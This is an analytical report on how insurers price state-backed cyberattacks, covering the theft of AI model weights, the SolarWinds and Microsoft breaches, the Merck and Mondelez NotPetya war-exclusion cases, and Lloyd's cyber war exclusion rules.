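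However, scans miss flaws that only the attacker knows about. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, released fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Amazon had seen attempts to exploit them four days earlier (Hinton, 2026, *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*). A company that passed a scan during those four days could still have been open to attack. A state that finds such a flaw has good reason to keep it secret for longer.

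States also reach their targets through suppliers. SolarWinds, an American company, sold network-monitoring software called Orion. Russian hackers inserted code into SolarWinds' software build process as early as October 2019, according to Graham in *The Bitsight Team Answers Your Questions About The SolarWinds Hack*. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent out updates that gave the hackers a way into its customers' servers. It estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed them, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Breach Tied To SolarWinds Holdings Inc.'s Software Update* (2020). The operation became known only late that year, when the security company FireEye announced that hackers had targeted it.

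An underwriter who examined one of those customers in the summer of 2020 might have found nothing wrong, because the malicious code came in a genuine update from a legitimate supplier. Insurers rightly reward customers for installing updates promptly, but in this case doing so left a customer more exposed than falling behind would have. A form might have recorded that the customer's contracts made suppliers responsible for security, but those terms would have helped in later lawsuits without keeping the code out.

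The ratings companies do not appear to have published how they graded SolarWinds itself before the discovery of the hack, but one has published the grade of a victim. In a submission to Congress, SecurityScorecard (2022) showed that the US Department of Homeland Security's score fell 15 points in mid-December 2020, from a B to a C, after the announcement of the hack. An underwriter who looked just before the announcement would have seen a B for a department that the hackers had already penetrated.

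Ratings companies test their grades mainly against breaches that become public. Bitsight's *The Future of Supply Chain Cyber Risk Management After SolarWinds* reports a comparison of the company's ratings of more than 27,000 companies with disclosed breaches over two years. Companies rated 400 or below were five times more likely to have a disclosed breach. If a spy stole a company's files and the company never found out, this kind of test would count its rating as a success.

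*SolarWinds Adviser Warned of Lax Security Years Before Hack* (Dissent, 2020) quotes Bloomberg reporting that a former security adviser to SolarWinds said management had ignored a warning and an improvement plan, set out in a 23-page presentation. An underwriter who interviewed the right people might have heard about this, but a scan could not have revealed it. Even so, the complaint would have been weak evidence that SolarWinds would end up distributing a Russian back door, because many security advisers think management ignores them and this does not happen to most of their companies.

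SolarWinds also shows how little a successful espionage campaign can cost insurers. Bitsight's *The Financial Impact of SolarWinds* gives an estimate, made with the risk-modelling company Kovrr, of $90 million in insured losses for incident response and forensic work. CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Could Cost Cyber Insurance Firms $90 Million* explains that the hackers collected data without disrupting their victims' businesses, and that many victims were federal agencies, which rarely buy insurance. NotPetya, which destroyed data and halted companies around the world, cost insurers more than $3 billion, according to an estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Insurers' Bill for SolarWinds Hack Estimated at Just $90 Million* (2021). The SolarWinds estimate dates from January 2021, only weeks after the hack was discovered, but the losses would have to be more than 30 times higher to match NotPetya's.

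In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, including American federal agencies, without needing anyone's password. When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass to its services. The hackers had stolen a key that Microsoft used to sign these tokens, so they could forge their own (TechTarget, 2024). Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, would not have stopped them because they never had to log in. An organisation could therefore have truthfully told its insurer that it used multifactor authentication and still have been breached in this way.

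The key dated from 2016. The hackers had been reading mail since May when the State Department, a Microsoft customer, detected them on 15 June and alerted the company, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture 'inadequate' after US government systems breached*. No rating of Microsoft from before the theft seems to be public. A federal review board later called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It had examined the operational and strategic decisions behind the intrusion, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*. An insurer's form covers few such decisions, and the board also had the advantage of hindsight.

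Insiders are even harder to assess from a distance. They were involved in 12 percent of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, often by mistake, but Verizon says insiders who deliberately take proprietary data are frequently the hardest to catch. An insurer can ask on a form whether a company checks its employees' backgrounds and removes their access when they leave, but the answers cannot show whether one of several hundred researchers has accepted money from a foreign government.

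### Two developers with the same answers

Suppose two AI developers apply for cyber insurance. Both require multifactor authentication, run endpoint detection, keep offline backups, fix serious flaws within a week and get excellent grades on a security scan. At the first, several hundred employees can copy the model weights to an ordinary computer. The second keeps the weights in isolated storage, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and vets everyone with access. The application form has no questions about how the weights are stored, how fast they could be copied out or who has access to them.

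If a state has a 4 percent yearly chance of stealing the weights from the weak developer and a 1 percent chance of stealing them from the strong one, and a theft would cost the insurer $50 million, the expected yearly losses are $2 million and $500,000. The two developers' applications are identical, so the insurer has to use the same estimate for both. If it believes that one in five such developers is strong, it will estimate the average risk at 3.4 percent and the expected loss at $1.7 million.

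More questions will not help if both developers can give the same answers. The insurer needs a test on which they are likely to perform differently, such as an expert team's attempt to remove a dummy file from the storage system. Suppose 90 percent of strong developers would pass, but only 10 percent of weak ones. A developer that passed would then have a 69 percent chance of being strong, and its expected loss would fall to about $960,000. The expected loss for a developer that failed would rise to about $1.96 million. The difference of $1 million a year would pay for a fairly thorough inspection.

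That calculation depends on the insurer covering a $50 million loss. It also relies on the 1 and 4 percent risks, which neither the insurer nor the developers would know.

### What a clean record proves

An insurer could try to learn the risk by waiting. Suppose it follows five developers for five years and no theft comes to light. If each developer's yearly risk is 1 percent, the chance of no theft in those 25 developer-years is 0.99 to the 25th power, or 78 percent. If the yearly risk is 4 percent, the chance is 36 percent. The clean record is therefore about twice as likely under the lower risk. An insurer that first considered the two risks equally likely would now put the chance of the lower one at 68 percent.

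This assumes that the developers discover every theft. If they discover only half, the yearly chance of a known theft falls to 0.5 percent or 2 percent, and a record with no known thefts becomes more likely in either case.

| Share of thefts discovered | Chance of a clean record if the yearly risk is 1% | Chance of a clean record if the yearly risk is 4% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 36% | 2.2 |
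| Half | 88% | 60% | 1.5 |
| One in five | 95% | 82% | 1.2 |

With a yearly risk as high as 11 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of 25 clean developer-years, even with perfect detection. The insurer would need nearly 100 clean developer-years, or about two decades with five developers, to favour the 1 percent risk over the 4 percent risk by 20 to 1. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, which is unlikely.

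The calculation also treats each developer-year as an independent trial. But a state that wanted model weights might attack all five developers in the same year, perhaps through a shared supplier. The 25 developer-years would then provide less information than 25 independent trials.

### Pricing without claims

Insurers would reply that they have never needed a long record of losses to price a rare event. They describe a scenario, ask experts how likely each step is, and multiply those probabilities by the covered cost. For a theft of weights, an insurer might put the chance that a state makes a serious attempt this year at 30 percent, the chance that it succeeds at 10 percent, and the chance that the developer discovers the theft at 50 percent. With a covered cost of $50 million, the expected loss is $750,000.

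The best example in insurers' favour comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers had very little data on reactor accidents, but estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 reactor-years. Trout writes that this was within the right order of magnitude, whereas the latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between a serious incident every four years and one every 200 years. Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophes quite well when they knowingly cover them, even under great uncertainty.

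The nuclear record shows that expert judgement can produce a usable price for a whole industry, but it is weaker evidence that insurers could tell one AI developer from another. An estimate within the right order of magnitude could still be off by a factor of several, and the strong and weak developers in the example differ by a factor of four. Nuclear insurers could also eventually check their estimate, because reactor operators know when they have had a serious accident, whereas an AI developer may not know when a state has attacked it. Reactor accidents, unlike attacks by a state, do not involve an adversary looking for the weakest point in the defences.

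Nuclear insurers did go beyond averages, though. Trout describes how they inspect plants, rate their safety and run accreditation programmes for operators, and argues that insurers do this when they have a lot of money at stake. An insurer that put specialists inside an AI developer could replace the guess of 10 percent with a better-informed estimate. If the specialists judged the chance of success to be 2 percent, the expected loss would fall to $150,000; at 30 percent, it would rise to $2.25 million. But RAND's experts disagreed about whether any defence could seriously hinder the most capable states, so two teams of specialists might produce estimates as far apart as these.

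A price based on expected claims could in principle also reward a developer for being unable to detect spies. Suppose the developer in the scenario installs better monitoring, which raises its chance of discovering a theft from 50 to 90 percent but does not prevent any thefts. The insurer's expected loss rises from $750,000 to $1.35 million. Better monitoring would often help stop thefts too, which would reduce the loss.

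Terrorism resembles state hacking more than reactor accidents do, because terrorists also choose their targets and adapt. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the US government had to support the market. The federal programme now requires scenario exercises, which can help insurers find dangers they had overlooked. Trout recommends such exercises for AI as well.

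### Insurers sell cyber war cover again

Some insurers have begun selling cover for certain state attacks that their standard policies exclude. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* (2026) describes this as a test of whether insurers can price a risk once thought uninsurable.

In May 2025, Markel launched a policy that covers companies for the indirect effects of war when they are not themselves the target. It offers up to $5 million per customer, and Markel has capped the total across all such policies, according to Insurance Business' *Markel introduces cyber war cover for indirect losses from state-linked attacks*. In Insurance Journal's *Markel Launches Affirmative Cyber Product for Collateral War Cover* (2025), Markel's director of cyber acknowledged that the initial limit was low but called the policy a step towards a solution for the whole market.

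Canopius, an insurer at Lloyd's, followed on 27 April 2026. Its policy covers state-sponsored attacks that are part of a physical war and, even without a war, those that significantly affect a country's operations. Customers can buy up to $10 million of cover, but they must already have a Canopius cyber policy with Canopius as the lead insurer on the first layer (Canopius, *Cyber War Insurance*, 2026).

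Neither company has published its prices, so outsiders cannot tell how much they depend on the customer's defences. Canopius assesses each customer individually and already has the customer's answers for the main policy, so its underwriters could take security into account. Its description of suitable customers mentions geopolitical exposure and dependence on digital systems, which affect how much a company would suffer in a cyber war but are weak evidence of how well it could resist one. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* argues that whether a policy pays for a state attack now depends more on who carried it out and in what circumstances than on the victim's security. That argument concerns claims, and an insurer could still charge a badly defended customer more.

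The low limits may explain how insurers can sell this cover without knowing much about how severe an attack would be. An insurer that cannot estimate whether an attack would cost a customer $20 million or $2 billion can cap its payout at $10 million. It can also cap its total payout across all customers, which limits its losses from an attack that hits many at once. But a low limit gives insurers less reason to inspect customers carefully. On a $10 million policy, a 4 percent yearly risk adds $300,000 to expected losses compared with a 1 percent risk. On a $50 million policy, it adds $1.5 million. Examining an AI developer's hardware, buildings, suppliers and staff could easily cost more than $300,000.

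These products would also be of little use for assessing the theft of model weights, even if their prices were public. A state could copy the weights in peacetime without interrupting anything, which would meet neither of Canopius's conditions.

### When AI finds the flaws

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos to the public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected technology companies access so that they could fix the flaws first. That month, Tracey-Lee Kus of the broker Aon told a conference that past claims were no longer enough to predict future ones, according to Insurance Times (2026). Insurers sell policies for 12 months and expect to have time to observe new attacks and adjust their prices, but in Kus's view AI had cut the time between finding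 a flaw and exploiting it from months to minutes.

For *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?*, Snape interviewed insurance executives, who were worried but mostly thought their industry could adapt. Jeff Kulikowski of Westfield Specialty said his company was reworking its forecasts and reconsidering what kinds of business to insure. Alessandro Lezzi of Beazley noted that AI models like Mythos were still expensive to run, which limited attackers' use of them, though this could change. Beazley had bought more than $1 billion of protection against an event that hit many customers at once. It had also begun asking customers which AI models they used, with what data and under what human supervision.

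Kulikowski was confident because of the industry's experience with ransomware. Insurers had not priced for it when it first surged, and they had "a year of pain" before they built a better model. They could learn that quickly because each ransomware claim gave them more information. If AI made espionage easier, the victims might not notice, and insurers would not get the claims they needed to correct their prices.

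PHP2Shell was an early sign of how insurers might respond. Attackers made millions of attempts to exploit the flaws in the weeks after the fixes came out, but few claims followed. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the insurer Coalition, explained that crashing a vulnerable server takes an afternoon, but taking control of one can take weeks or months, and the claim comes later still. AI may be shortening that delay. According to the training company OffSec, researchers at the security firm Wiz used AI to do in a week what had taken a top team months.

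Insurers and brokers have responded mainly by paying more attention to speed. Chubb has an endorsement that gives customers 45 days to fix a published flaw. Many would struggle to comply, since the median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Glyn Thoms of the broker WTW wants underwriters to ask whether a company can find flaws quickly, investigate a possible intrusion and manage suppliers that run the same software. These questions are much more relevant to what happened at SolarWinds and Microsoft than whether the company has a security policy.

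AI could eventually give insurers better evidence about some of the methods that states use. Finding an unknown software flaw and turning it into a working attack used to require rare skills. Criminals who can use AI to do this cheaply will demand ransoms, which lead to claims, whereas a spy's attack would have led to none. As of June 2026, Willis had not yet seen AI emerge as a separate cause of claims. Even if it does, insurers would learn about software flaws from those claims, but much less about bribed employees or a supplier that a state has spent years infiltrating.

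## What did the courts decide in Merck's NotPetya case?

The 2017 NotPetya attack, unlike most espionage, led to large insurance claims. The drugmaker Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was a hostile act by the Russian government. Merck won in two New Jersey courts, in December 2021 and May 2023. It settled with the last of the insurers in January 2024, just before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

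### How the malware reached Merck

Merck and other companies operating in Ukraine used a program called M.E. Doc to send invoices and tax data to the Ukrainian government. By mid-April 2017, hackers had broken into the systems that M.E. Doc's maker used to write the program and send out updates. They added back doors to the updates, which a Merck server in Ukraine downloaded during its automatic checks for new versions. The hackers could then send Merck's network commands disguised as routine update checks. Merck gave this account in an internal report, which the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, quoted in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023).

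On 27 June 2017, NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and about 20,000 within five minutes. It eventually infected more than 40,000. The malware encrypted files and left the machines inoperable, which disrupted Merck's manufacturing, research and sales. It also displayed a ransom demand, and victims around the world paid thousands of dollars within hours. They could not have recovered their files, because no decryption key existed, according to *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys that takes the insurers' side. NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the largest oil producer, Rosneft.

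An underwriter examining Merck that spring would have faced the same difficulty as with SolarWinds' customers three years later. But the underwriter could have asked whether Merck had divided its network into separate sections, which can slow the spread of malware inside a company. Because of the kind of insurance Merck had bought, the courts never had to consider how good its defences were.

### A claim on property insurance

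Merck claimed under 26 all-risks property policies, and the lawsuit did not involve a standalone cyber policy. An all-risks policy covers any accidental cause of loss that the insurer has not excluded, whereas a "named perils" policy covers only the causes it lists. Under New Jersey law, a customer with an all-risks policy can generally recover even if it was careless, unless it committed fraud or other intentional misconduct. The insurers therefore could not defeat Merck's claim by showing that it had protected its network badly.

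The policies had taken effect on 1 June, less than four weeks before the attack. Together they provided $1.75 billion of cover, in three layers, above a $150 million deductible. The insurers would owe about $1.25 billion on a loss of $1.4 billion if no exclusion applied.

Merck's policies defined physical damage to include "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data, coding, program or software". Another clause covered lost business when computer equipment failed because of a malicious act "directed at" Merck. The insurers did not dispute that the loss fell within the cover, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Pastor and Strutt, 2023), which was written in support of Merck for trade groups representing manufacturers, drug companies and restaurants. The insurers might have argued that the attack was not directed at Merck, since they believed the real target was Ukraine, but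 they relied on the policies' war exclusion instead.

### What each side thought the exclusion meant

The exclusion removed cover for losses caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war". The action had to come from a government or sovereign power, military, naval or air forces, or an agent of one of these. The exclusion applied even if other causes contributed to the loss.

Merck reported its loss in July 2017, and the insurers first raised the exclusion in March 2018. On 2 August 2018 Merck sued its insurers, more than 30 of them according to its law firm, Covington (2023). Most of the insurers still contesting the claim in 2023 had formally denied it on 20 August 2018. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely responsible. Merck disputed this, and the courts decided the case without settling who was behind the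 attack.

In the Appellate Division, the insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya. They relied instead on "hostile", which they took to mean adverse, unfriendly or showing a desire to harm. On that reading, the exclusion applied to any harmful act a government committed out of ill will.

James Rocap, a lawyer for the insurer AIG, told the judges in February 2023 that Russia had launched NotPetya to cripple Ukraine's government and main businesses. He called Merck's losses "collateral damage", according to Liberatore's *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (2023). Laura Foggan, who represented an insurance trade association, argued that insurers could not be expected to list every action that a broad exclusion covers. Kennedys makes the same point by noting that the exclusion does not mention bombs, aeroplanes or rockets either.

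Merck argued in the trial court that NotPetya was a form of ransomware and not an official act of a state. Its main argument, which did not depend on who had launched the attack, was that it had reasonably understood the exclusion to concern the use of armed force, and that earlier court decisions supported this reading. Its lawyer Mark Mosier told the appeal judges that dictionaries still define war as the use of armed force and define "cyberwar" separately. He added that even if a cyberattack could be an act of war, planting malware in accounting software and interrupting a company's business was not.

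Judge Heidi Currier asked Rocap whether insurers had ever used the exclusion to deny a claim for a cyberattack. He said he knew of no such case, but also of no earlier situation like NotPetya. She also wondered how the attack could have been warlike when so much of the damage was in the United States, where Merck suffered over 80 percent of its losses. Her court did not rely on this point in its ruling, and it would have been a weak basis for one, because an attack can be warlike even if most of its damage falls outside the intended target.

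### The trial court's decision

Judge Thomas Walsh ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021. Some accounts date the decision to January 2022 because the court published it on 13 January, as S&P Global reported. Walsh granted partial summary judgment, which lets a judge decide an issue without a trial when the relevant facts are undisputed.

Walsh consulted dictionaries and earlier cases and concluded that the exclusion plainly did not apply. He wrote that no court had applied such an exclusion to "anything remotely close to the facts herein". He also blamed the insurers for keeping the same wording for many years, although both sides knew that cyberattacks had become more common and that states carried out some of them. Because the insurers had not changed the exclusion to warn Merck that it covered cyberattacks, Merck was entitled to assume that it "applied only to traditional forms of warfare".

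Walsh considered what a customer would have understood the wording to mean. He did not ask whether an underwriter could have predicted an attack like NotPetya, or whether the premium had allowed for one.

Kennedys objects that this reasoning is circular. Insurers needed to add cyberattacks to the exclusion only if "hostile or warlike action" did not already include them, and that was the question Walsh had to decide. The firm also points out that the word "traditional" is not in the exclusion. In *When Security Paradigms Fail*, a survey for a legal journal, Trope criticises Walsh for ignoring Russia's long record of using cyberattacks to cause warlike damage, such as the attack that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015. But Trope also faults the insurers for assuming that the meaning of their old wording would change with technology.

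Merck's supporters had evidence that the insurers could have worded their policies more clearly. Pastor and Strutt describe a standard clause, CL380, available since 2003, that excludes losses from the use of any computer, malicious code or virus "as a means of inflicting harm". Some of Merck's insurers had included cyber exclusions in their policies, but those still fighting Merck in 2023 had not.

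However, the absence of CL380 does not quite prove that the insurers meant to cover attacks by states, which is what Merck needed. The clause excludes attacks by criminals as well as by states, so an insurer willing to cover criminal malware but not government attacks would have found it far too broad. Leaving it out therefore showed only that the insurers intended to cover cyberattacks in general. They could still have written a narrower clause to exclude attacks by states.

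Pastor and Strutt also collected public statements from the insurance industry. In 2018 the broker Marsh said a cyberattack should fall under a war exclusion only if its results were comparable to those of military force. Tim Zeilman of the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler called the question a "gray area" and said his company had never used the war exclusions in its cyber policies to deny a claim. A year later Tracie Grella, who ran AIG's cyber insurance business worldwide, said the company knew of no NotPetya claim that had been denied.

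Grella was probably thinking of cyber policies, since Merck was already suing an AIG company over its property insurance. Marsh was hardly neutral, since it was a broker for customers. But if insurers could not say whether the exclusion covered NotPetya, Merck could reasonably have been unsure too.

### The Appellate Division's decision

On 1 May 2023, three appeal judges upheld Walsh's ruling. Many insurers had settled with Merck by then, leaving eight, including Zurich, AIG's National Union and a Lloyd's syndicate. They were contesting $699,475,000 of cover, just under 40 percent of Merck's total. That figure was their share of the policies' limits, so they might have owed less on a loss of $1.4 billion.

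The judges started with New Jersey's rules for interpreting insurance policies. A customer must show that its loss falls within the cover, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Courts interpret cover broadly and exclusions narrowly. If the wording has two reasonable meanings, they choose the one that favours the customer. But they give clear words their ordinary meaning and do not invent ambiguities to help the customer.

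The judges applied these rules and held that the exclusion "requires the involvement of military action". A government acting out of ill will was not enough. They would have had to stretch "hostile" to "its outer limit" to exclude Merck's loss. The exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a non-military company that supplied accounting software to non-military customers, whether or not a government was behind the attack.

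The Appellate Division looked at how courts had applied war clauses, rather than basing its decision on the insurers' failure to update their wording, as Walsh had. No earlier case involved a cyberattack or this exact wording, but the judges discussed several with similar clauses.

| Case | What happened | Did the court treat the loss as one caused by war? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vanderbilt* (1920) | A German submarine sank the passenger ship *Lusitania* | Yes | A navy acted on its government's orders during a war |
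| *Queen Insurance* (1922) | Two ships in a wartime convoy collided | No | Faulty navigation caused the collision |
| *Stanbery* (1953) | A mine killed an American soldier in Korea | Yes | Korea was a war in the ordinary sense, whatever its legal status |
| *International Dairy* (1970) | A parachute flare set fire to a milk plant near Saigon | Yes | An aircraft dropped the flare as part of military operations |
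| *Pan Am* (1974) | Hijackers seized an airliner, which exploded after everyone had left | No | War means hostilities between governments, or bodies acting as governments |
| *Holiday Inns* (1983) | Fighting between factions damaged a hotel in Beirut | No | The factions were not sovereign or nearly sovereign states |
| *Diamond Shamrock* (1992) | Veterans sought compensation for exposure to the herbicide Agent Orange | Yes | The herbicide's only foreseeable use was to wage war in Vietnam |
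| *Universal Cable* (2019) | A company suffered losses when Hamas fired rockets into Israel | No | Hamas was not acting as a sovereign government |

The judges concluded that such clauses apply to actions "clearly connected to war or, at least, to a military action or objective". The four cases in which the courts found that war had caused the loss fit this description well, because in each a state's armed forces were fighting a war.

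The other four cases help Merck less than they seem to. In *Pan Am*, *Holiday Inns* and *Universal Cable*, the customers won largely because the people who did the damage were not acting for a government. Merck's insurers claimed a government had launched NotPetya, and the judges in Merck's case said they would reach the same conclusion if it had. Those three earlier cases therefore offer little guidance on how to treat a deliberate attack by a state.

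The judges compared NotPetya to the convoy collision in *Queen Insurance*. The ships were sailing close together because of the war, but bad navigation was the immediate cause of the collision. The judges reasoned that NotPetya similarly lacked a strong enough link to a military action or objective. The comparison is not very persuasive, because somebody deliberately wrote NotPetya to destroy data, whereas nobody attacked the ships.

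*International Dairy* is a better case for the insurers. The milk plant was a civilian business, and the flare landed there by accident and was not designed to destroy anything. The court still applied the war exclusion because the flare came from a military operation. A civilian victim and an unintended loss are therefore not enough to defeat such an exclusion.

### Was an attack by military intelligence "hostile"?

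In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, the military intelligence agency within the general staff of Russia's armed forces, over NotPetya and other cyberattacks (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*). If the charges are true, a branch of Russia's military attacked Ukraine, with which Russia had been in armed conflict since 2014, and most people would call that hostile in everyday speech.

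Five specialists in international and cyber law made the most forceful version of this criticism in a brief to the state's Supreme Court (Menapace and Kennedy (2023), in *Brief for Amici Curiae Experts in International Law*). Most were former officials of the US defence and homeland security departments or the military's Cyber Command. Their lawyers, Menapace and Kennedy, argued that the Appellate Division had misunderstood the attack, because the hackers used M.E. Doc to reach Ukraine's government, military and economy and were not targeting the software's maker. If a bomb had destroyed Merck's computers, they wrote, nobody would doubt that it could count as a hostile act, even if the attacker had been aiming at something nearby.

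The specialists also objected that the judges had decided a disputed question of fact without a trial. The Appellate Division described NotPetya as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". The specialists thought the evidence suggested otherwise, and wanted a trial court to examine who launched the attack, how it worked, whom it was meant to harm and what it was meant to achieve.

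The weakest part of the ruling seems to be the judges' view that it made no difference whether Russia was responsible. Given that view, they could reasonably leave the question undecided, but their own test allowed the exclusion to apply to an action clearly connected to a military objective. Evidence that the GRU had used NotPetya to weaken Ukraine during a war would have been relevant to that test. On a motion for summary judgment, courts are supposed to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that would lose without a trial, here the insurers.

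The insurers made it easier for the judges to reject their case by defining "hostile" as anything unfriendly. Under that definition, the exclusion would apply to a government agent who burned down a warehouse out of spite, even if there was no conflict between the two countries. Kennedys points out that Walsh himself quoted a narrower definition from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, in which "hostile" means characteristic of an enemy or engaged in actual hostilities. An attack by the GRU on Ukraine could readily fit that definition.

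The exclusion also applied to action "in time of peace or war" and listed governments separately from armed forces. Both suggest that it could cover more than ordinary battles. But it referred to "hindering, combating, or defending against" an attack, which sounds like the work of soldiers.

The judges decided that the ordinary meaning of an exclusion is its narrowest clear meaning, not the broadest one in a dictionary. They thought the plain wording favoured Merck, so they did not need to call it ambiguous. Merck also had a strong case if the wording was ambiguous. Under New Jersey's rules, the insurers would lose if Merck's reading was fair, even if "hostile" was also a fair description of NotPetya.

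The insurance trade association argued that courts should take into account the sophistication of a customer like Merck, a multinational with professional advisers. Pastor and Strutt replied that insurers use the same standard wording for many customers, and that it should mean the same thing for a drug company as for a homeowner. They also argued that a company can be expert in making medicines without being expert in insurance. The Appellate Division did not have to resolve this dispute.

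Another objection concerns the purpose of war exclusions. The Appellate Division had explained in *Diamond Shamrock* that they protect insurers "in circumstances in which it is impossible to evaluate the risks". Menapace and Kennedy argued that destructive cyberattacks in wartime create exactly those circumstances. This is a serious argument, since insurers have so little evidence for pricing attacks by states. But it is also a reason for insurers to write clear exclusions, so that customers know a risk is excluded while they can still buy other cover, rather than finding out after an attack.

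International lawyers disagreed. Four law professors and former government lawyers supported Merck, arguing that "war" and "hostilities" refer to armed force between states and that the US government had been careful not to widen those terms. One of them later warned in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation* that interpretations adopted in insurance cases could affect other areas in unforeseen ways.

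In *Stanbery*, the New Jersey court held that "war" in a private contract should have its ordinary and realistic meaning, not a technical legal one, so international law may not be the best guide. This weakens the arguments of both groups of specialists. A cyberattack could be a method of warfare under international law even if a company's risk manager would not recognise it as "hostile or warlike action".

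### Two settlements and no final ruling

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed on 19 July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal, according to Carrier Management (2023). On 3 January 2024, shortly before oral argument, three of the insurers told the court that the hearing was off because the parties had settled. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) noted that a ruling could have set a national precedent. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024), so outsiders do not know how much of the disputed cover the insurers paid. The court dismissed the appeals later that month in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2024).

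The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich. NotPetya damaged 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops and cost it more than $100 million, according to court documents described by SC Media. Like Merck, Mondelez had an all-risks property policy that expressly covered damage from malicious code, and the two companies' war exclusions were almost identical.

Zurich was less consistent than Merck's insurers. It first agreed to advance Mondelez $10 million, then denied the claim on 1 June 2018 because of the exclusion. It withdrew the denial in July and reinstated it in October, according to *Insurance in Times of War* (Masters, 2022), whose account is based on Mondelez's complaint. Mondelez sued in Illinois the day after Zurich reinstated the denial.

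In the Illinois case, a jury was to decide whether the conflict between Russia and Ukraine brought the claim within the exclusion. The trial might have produced the examination of the facts that Merck's critics wanted, but Mondelez and Zurich announced a settlement on 27 October 2022, the day the two-week trial was expected to end (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). Craig Dunn of the broker Aon was not surprised. He told The Record that Zurich had been "in a bit of hot water" while Mondelez felt it had a fairly strong position (*Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*).

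The Mondelez settlement is not evidence that the exclusion did not apply, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the fear of an unfavourable precedent. No jury decided whether NotPetya was a hostile act, and no state's highest court ruled on the old wording.

The Merck settlement probably left the Appellate Division's ruling intact, according to lawyer Peter Halprin in Haynes Boone's *Halprin in HealthcareInfoSecurity* (2024). Courts in other states may find the decision persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Even in New Jersey, the old exclusion might apply to a different attack, because the judges refused to specify which cyberattacks it could cover. An insurer could still try to use it if, for example, a state disabled an army's communications during an invasion and the malware spread to a nearby company.

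The ruling has little bearing on policies with newer exclusions. *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023), a commentary by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advised insurers that they would need specific wording to exclude state-backed attacks unconnected to military action. In November 2021, a few weeks before Walsh's decision, the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, had already published four model exclusions that explicitly mentioned cyber operations.

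## Which state-backed attacks does Lloyd's require insurers to exclude?

Lloyd's requires insurers in its market to exclude losses from war, and losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Insurers may still cover other state-backed attacks. Lloyd's set these minimum requirements in Market Bulletin Y5381 on 16 August 2022, and applied them to standalone cyber policies that started or renewed from 31 March 2023.

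Summaries often make the rule sound broader than it is. Intelligent Insurer, for example, introduced its August 2026 article on cyber war cover by stating that cyber policies had excluded state-backed attacks for three years. Lloyd's own wording makes this mistake easy. One sentence of the bulletin, quoted in Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022), calls for a clause "excluding liability for losses arising from any state backed cyber-attack", but the list of minimum requirements is much narrower.

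### The five requirements

Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*, a law firm's commentary, sets out what a policy must do:

1. It must exclude losses from war, whether or not anyone has declared it. A policy that already has a separate war exclusion does not need another.

2. It must exclude losses from state-backed attacks that cause significant impairment, either to a state's ability to function or to its security capabilities. An attack that ruins one company but leaves the country running normally would not usually meet this test, so an insurer may cover it.

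3. It must make clear whether it covers computers outside the impaired state. Lloyd's does not dictate the answer. After an attack that cripples a European country, one syndicate may cover a customer's computers in Chicago while another refuses.

4. It must give the insurer and the customer a robust basis for agreeing on attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack.

5. It must define its key terms clearly.

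Lloyd's could agree to exceptions. Insurers could leave most policies already in force unchanged, but had to rewrite those with more than 12 months left to run on 31 March 2023.

No court has yet decided what counts as significant impairment. The law firm Simmons & Simmons expects attacks on infrastructure or international payment systems to qualify, but considers it a high threshold that an attack must prevent a country from functioning (*State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, 2026). It is also unclear how long the impairment must last. If an attack disabled a country's air defences for a day, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied from the moment they failed. The customer could reply that an impairment lasting only a day is not significant.

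### The definitions that decide a claim

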